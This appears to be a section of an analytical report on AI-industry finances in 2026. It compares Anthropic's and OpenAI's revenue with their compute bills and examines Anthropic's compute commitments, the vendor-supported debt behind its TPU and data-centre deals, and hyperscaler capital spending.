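Anthropic published its accounts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October ahead of a planned stock-market listing. An amendment on 2 November added unaudited third-quarter results. Revenue that quarter was $16.96 billion, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Compute and infrastructure cost $9.86 billion, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. Anthropic had spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023, and that spending has since grown about 4× a year, according to Epoch AI's Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

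| | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.2 billion | $2.3 billion | $0.50 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | $2.0 billion | $0.68 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

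The compute bill for each of the first two quarters of 2026 is calculated from the half-year total of $8.945 billion in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) and Sacra's ratio for the second quarter.

Anthropic spent more on compute than it earned in the first nine months of 2025. By early 2026 its revenue exceeded its compute spending, and in the third quarter of 2026 revenue was 12 times as high as a year earlier, while compute spending was 4.8 times as high. But between the second and third quarters of 2026, compute spending grew faster than revenue, by 78% compared with 47%. Each extra dollar of compute spending came with $1.25 of extra revenue, down from about $3.15 the quarter before.

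Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion in the third quarter.

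Anthropic doesn't give the size of the short-term premium, but it would have to be about 50% to explain the whole fall in the ratio of revenue to compute spending, assuming that Anthropic had bought little short-term capacity in the previous quarter. At the second quarter's ratio of 2.08, revenue of $16.96 billion would have gone with a compute bill of $8.15 billion, $1.7 billion less than the actual bill. A 50% premium is steep, though not implausible when rents for H100 chips had risen 38% in the five months to March. Price cuts also lowered the ratio. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices on new models and contract discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the two quarters.

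Cash flow is a better guide than net loss to whether Anthropic can pay its bills. Of the quarter's $23.3 billion net loss, about $21.9 billion is an accounting charge, mostly because notes that investors can convert into shares rose in value with the company. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, after using up $2 billion in the same months of 2025. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the inflow for the first half at $3.9 billion, so the third quarter added about $2.7 billion despite an operating loss.

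Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. It therefore had plenty of money when it paid a premium for short-term compute, as the supply view predicts. The accounts also support the technology view, because customers paid for almost all the compute Anthropic used in 2026. However, that record covers only three quarters, and costs grew faster than sales in the last one.

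### OpenAI's gap

OpenAI's revenue has grown about as fast as its compute bill but has stayed below it. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the company's cloud bill would exceed $15 billion that year, about three times the 2024 figure. Its 2025 revenue was about $13 billion, according to press reports. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

The best public measure of OpenAI's 2026 revenue is its annualised rate. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that this rate rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. It also puts the combined rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026, of which Anthropic had $9 billion, so OpenAI's rate was about $21 billion. If OpenAI's rate keeps rising at its January-to-August pace, its 2026 revenue will be roughly $36 billion.

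| | Compute bill | Revenue | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | More than $15 billion | $13 billion | At most $0.87 |
| OpenAI, 2026 (estimate) | $50 billion | $36 billion | $0.72 |
| Anthropic, 2025 (estimate) | $6.8 billion | $4.6 billion | $0.67 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026, annualised | $39 billion | $68 billion | $1.72 |

The two companies had similar ratios of revenue to compute spending in 2025, but the ratios have since diverged. OpenAI's estimated shortfall on compute grows from about $2 billion in 2025 to about $14 billion in 2026, before staff and other costs. When revenue and costs both triple, their ratio stays the same but the dollar gap triples, so investors have to provide three times as much. OpenAI's growing shortfall fits the expectations view much better than Anthropic's accounts do.

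The comparison may be too favourable to Anthropic, because part of its growth came from overtaking a rival. You and Bye therefore combine the two companies' figures. Combined annualised revenue still rose 3.5-fold between January and August 2026, to $105 billion, while combined compute spending was running at about $90 billion a year. In 2025, the companies' revenue covered only about four-fifths of their compute spending.

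### Serving customers and training models

These ratios compare total revenue with total compute spending, but a developer needs much of its compute to run its models for paying customers. Only the revenue left after paying for that compute can fund larger training runs.

Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 spending from reports in The Information. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models, which Epoch AI takes to be its research compute. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, was 40%. On revenue of $4.5 billion, that implies $2.7 billion of compute for serving customers and leaves $1.8 billion, less than half the cost of research compute. Outside money paid for the rest, plus $2.9 billion in salaries and other costs. MiniMax and Z.ai each had enough revenue left in 2025, after the cost of serving customers, to pay for only about a tenth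 of their research compute.

Epoch AI calls its estimates for Anthropic somewhat speculative, but their total of $6.8 billion is consistent with the later filing. The filing shows $4.4 billion for the first nine months of 2025, which leaves $2.4 billion for the fourth quarter. That is between the $2.0 billion for the third quarter and the $3.4 billion for the first quarter of 2026.

Serving has since become much cheaper relative to revenue. At the 2025 rate of 60 cents per dollar of revenue, serving would have cost $10.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than Anthropic's entire compute bill. PitchBook (2026) estimated in mid-2026 that the second-quarter gross margin was about 44%, which implies serving costs of $6.5 billion. All of Anthropic's compute cost $5.6 billion that quarter, so either the margin was higher or the serving costs included large items other than compute.

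The expense line in the filing covers both uses of compute, so the table uses three possible serving costs for the third quarter of 2026.

| Serving cost per dollar of revenue | Serving | Left for research compute | Research compute at an annual rate, compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | $3.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 6.3× |
| 30 cents | $5.1 billion | $4.8 billion | 4.7× |
| 40 cents | $6.8 billion | $3.1 billion | 3.0× |

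In every row, Anthropic's research budget has at least tripled in little more than a year, and it takes up less than half of the revenue left after the cost of serving customers. Sales have therefore paid for a larger research budget as well as for serving more customers. If Anthropic spent a tenth of that budget on final training runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, it would spend between $1.2 billion and $2.6 billion a year on them, which is consistent with the forecast of a billion-dollar run around the start of 2027.

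Better AI may raise a company's research budget directly, before any customer has paid for the model that the research produces. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) starts from an estimate by METR that AI has greatly sped up Anthropic's research. Researchers who produce ideas faster need more compute to test them, so Tadepalli argues that the company has a strong incentive to increase research compute in proportion.

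### Commitments and the revenue they need

Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. The total has climbed quickly. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that draws on The Information, put Anthropic's compute deals at $517 billion in early September and OpenAI's at $750 billion.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) breaks the commitments down by date. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the twelve months to September 2027 and about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045. About $213.8 billion is in contracts that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions not yet met. Some of the other contracts are "take-or-pay", so Anthropic has to pay even for capacity it doesn't use. Arrangements without a fixed price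 could add another $150–175 billion.

Anthropic's revenue must cover its other costs as well as these payments. Excluding stock-based pay and the donation charge, those costs came to about $4.6 billion in the third quarter, or $18.5 billion a year. If they stayed at that level, Anthropic would need about $88 billion of revenue in the year to September 2027. It would then need about $135 billion a year until the end of 2030, assuming the remaining payments are spread evenly. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $80 billion at the end of October 2026. Revenue would have to grow about 10% from that level to cover the first year and about 70% to cover the later ones. Anthropic will probably need more revenue than this, since its other costs will rise and more customers may need more compute than it has reserved.

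If revenue instead stayed at $80 billion, Anthropic would be short by about $8 billion in the first year and $55 billion in each later year. Its $132 billion in cash and short-term investments would last until about the start of 2030. This is much safer than the position in Dario Amodei's bankruptcy example. Anthropic could also drop some contracts. Either company can cancel its $1.25 billion-a-month deal with SpaceX at ninety days' notice, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter analysis of Anthropic's contracts by Cape Fear Advisors.

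According to Sacra, Anthropic's customers had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of future revenue at the end of September, a fifth of what Anthropic owes its suppliers over the next twelve months. Most customers pay for what they use and can stop at any time. Usage-based payments made up 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue. Anthropic's current sales cover its current bills, but its ability to meet its commitments depends on forecast sales.

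If Anthropic signed no further commitments, its payments would rise from the current rate of $39 billion a year to an average of $116 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030, which is growth of about 1.5× a year. PitchBook calculates that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May requires revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030, or growth of 1.5× to 1.6× a year from the third quarter's level. If budgets grew 1.5× a year and price-performance 1.4×, compute would grow about 2.1× a year.

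Anthropic will almost certainly sign more contracts before 2030, and Mowshowitz expects it to need more compute than it has reserved. But even if investors are right about the company's value, its revenue would still grow too slowly to pay for compute bills that quadruple every year. This is good evidence for the ceiling argument, which doesn't require investors to lose confidence.

### Borrowing on a supplier's credit

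Comparing a developer's revenue with its compute bills shows whether it can afford to rent compute, but someone still has to buy the hardware. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the project, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026.

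The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending, joined by Blackstone and several banks. The borrower is a company that exists only for this deal. It buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the machines. The lenders release the money in about sixteen stages as the machines arrive, so the debt never far exceeds the value of the equipment that secures it.

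Broadcom, which supplies the TPU systems with Google, supports most of the debt. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the machines, and it then covers what the supported lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. This is vendor-supported financing, since the supplier lends its credit to a deal that increases its own sales. The debt has three parts, called tranches:

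| Tranche | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's support | Order of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | Yes | First |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | First |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | After A1 and A2 |

If Anthropic defaulted after borrowing the full amount and before repaying any of it, the loss would depend on what the machines sold for.

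| Price of the machines | Loss for tranche B | Broadcom pays | Loss for tranches A1 and A2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | $2.5 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $20 billion | $4.5 billion | $10 billion | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $4.5 billion | $20 billion | Nothing |
| Nothing | $4.5 billion | $29 billion | $1 billion |

The supported lenders are almost completely safe as long as Broadcom can pay. Broadcom's own risk is moderate in ordinary conditions. At the 28% annual depreciation rate in Cottier and colleagues' cost model, and with Anthropic repaying a fifth of the debt each year, the debt would exceed the machines' value by about $2.6 billion after one year and after two. Tranche B would absorb all of that shortfall. Broadcom would have to pay only if the machines sold for much less than normal depreciation implies. A general slump in AI could cause that, and it would also reduce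 Broadcom's chip sales.

The interest rates show how much the lenders trust Anthropic. Tranche B pays 2.75 percentage points more than A2. If B's lenders expected to lose everything in a default, the extra interest would compensate them for about a 2.5% chance of default each year, or 12% over the five-year lease. Their actual estimate could be higher, because they might recover part of their loan from the machines, or lower, because lenders also want extra return for taking risk. Epoch AI points out that the 2.75 points also compensate B's lenders for being repaid last, so the gap overstates the value of Broadcom's support.

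Lenders were therefore willing to rely on Anthropic for only 13% of the debt. Broadcom's support saved at most $660 million a year in interest on A2, which is small compared with Anthropic's compute bill. The support probably did more to increase the amount lent, because lenders who would not have taken on $34.5 billion of Anthropic's risk could accept Broadcom's risk.

The remaining $15.2 billion is for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Separate project companies borrow the money, build the sites and rent them to Fluidstack, which provides the capacity to Anthropic. Google protects the lenders against part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying rent. Google received rights to buy shares in TeraWulf, the developer of the Lake Mariner site in New York, in return for supporting that site.

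Lake Mariner's $3.2 billion of debt carries 7.75% interest, two percentage points more than the Broadcom-supported A2 debt, even though Google backs the rent. Google's support for each lease begins only when that lease starts, so until then the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the buildings. Part of the interest compensates them for the risk of construction delays, which comes from physical supply, not from doubts about Anthropic's revenue.

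Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Investors committed most of the loans while Anthropic was still small, which supports this conclusion. But they lent during a boom, on a forecast that turned out to be too low, and there hasn't been a bad year since.

Vendor-supported financing may also be hard to expand. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to use the same structure for more than 20 gigawatts of capacity by 2028. At the first deal's ratio, that could require up to $690 billion of debt and $580 billion of support from Broadcom. A guarantee of that size would be worth much less to lenders, because Broadcom might be unable to honour it. Lenders would then have to accept more of the developers' credit risk, as the holders of tranche B did, or other large companies would have to provide support.

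### Cash at the hyperscalers

Hyperscalers are financing much larger amounts. Axios reported in April that their AI capital spending would reach nearly $700 billion in 2026. Until recently these companies could pay for their expansion with operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests in new assets. Most of that cash comes from advertising, software, online shopping and ordinary cloud services, so their ability to spend depended little on AI revenue.

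Epoch AI projects that the combined capex of the five largest hyperscalers will overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Suppose both start at $700 billion a year. If capex keeps growing 70% a year and cash flow grows 25%, which is somewhat generous for companies of this size, the five would need about $315 billion of outside money in the first year and $930 billion in the second. That would pay for a quarter of their capex in the first year and almost half in the second. The Bank of England, which has warned about this borrowing, expects hyperscalers to issue about $315 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026.

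AI revenue does not yet cover hardware spending on this scale. If hyperscalers wrote off $700 billion of capex evenly over five years, the cost would be $140 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together spend about $90 billion a year on compute, and some of that goes to other suppliers, such as SpaceX. Revenue from other cloud customers and the hyperscalers' own products has to cover the rest, as well as the cost of every other year's capex. Some of these sources may well bring in enough. Meta, for example, could recover the cost of its chips through better advertising, but that income would not be reported as AI revenue.

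Share prices have already fallen at smaller companies whose only business is renting out AI chips. EconoTimes, citing Reuters, reported that shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN had fallen more than 30% in October as investors compared spending on AI infrastructure with revenue.

### Figures that would change the judgement

Based on evidence up to late 2026, AI revenue is keeping up with compute bills at Anthropic but trailing them at OpenAI. At both companies, it is far from covering the machines they will use next. Lenders and suppliers are paying for those machines based on revenue forecasts. Technology explains why forecast revenue is so high, but the expectations view describes the financing better. A fall in expectations would slow the growth of training compute even if Anthropic stayed profitable.

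The first figure to watch is Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute spending. If its other costs stay at the third quarter's 27% of revenue, it needs about $1.38 to break even, before stock-based pay and donations. It earned $1.72 in the third quarter. If revenue and compute spending kept growing at that quarter's rates, the ratio would fall to $1.42 in the last quarter of 2026 and $1.18 in the first quarter of 2027, when investors would again be covering part of its costs. If cheaper long-term capacity brought the ratio back above $2, that would suggest a temporary compute shortage had caused the fall, which would strengthen the case for the supply view.

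OpenAI, which filed confidentially for its own listing in June 2026, will have to publish accounts before it can sell shares. If its 2026 revenue is above $50 billion, its sales would cover its compute spending, and the case for the technology view would no longer rest on one company. If revenue is closer to $30 billion, the gap between revenue and compute spending would be widening faster than estimated here.

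Figures on how developers divide compute between serving and research would show whether revenue is paying for larger training runs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures and gives a snapshot from inside the company. If several developers published such figures regularly, outsiders could see whether research budgets grow with sales or keep growing when sales slow.

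The terms of the next financing deals would show whether lenders are starting to trust developers' own revenue. If the share of debt without supplier support rises well above 13% at about the same interest rate, developers could keep borrowing after suppliers reach the limit of what they can guarantee. If lenders require supplier support for all the debt, or charge much more than 8.5% without it, spending could grow only as far as the credit of a few large suppliers allows.
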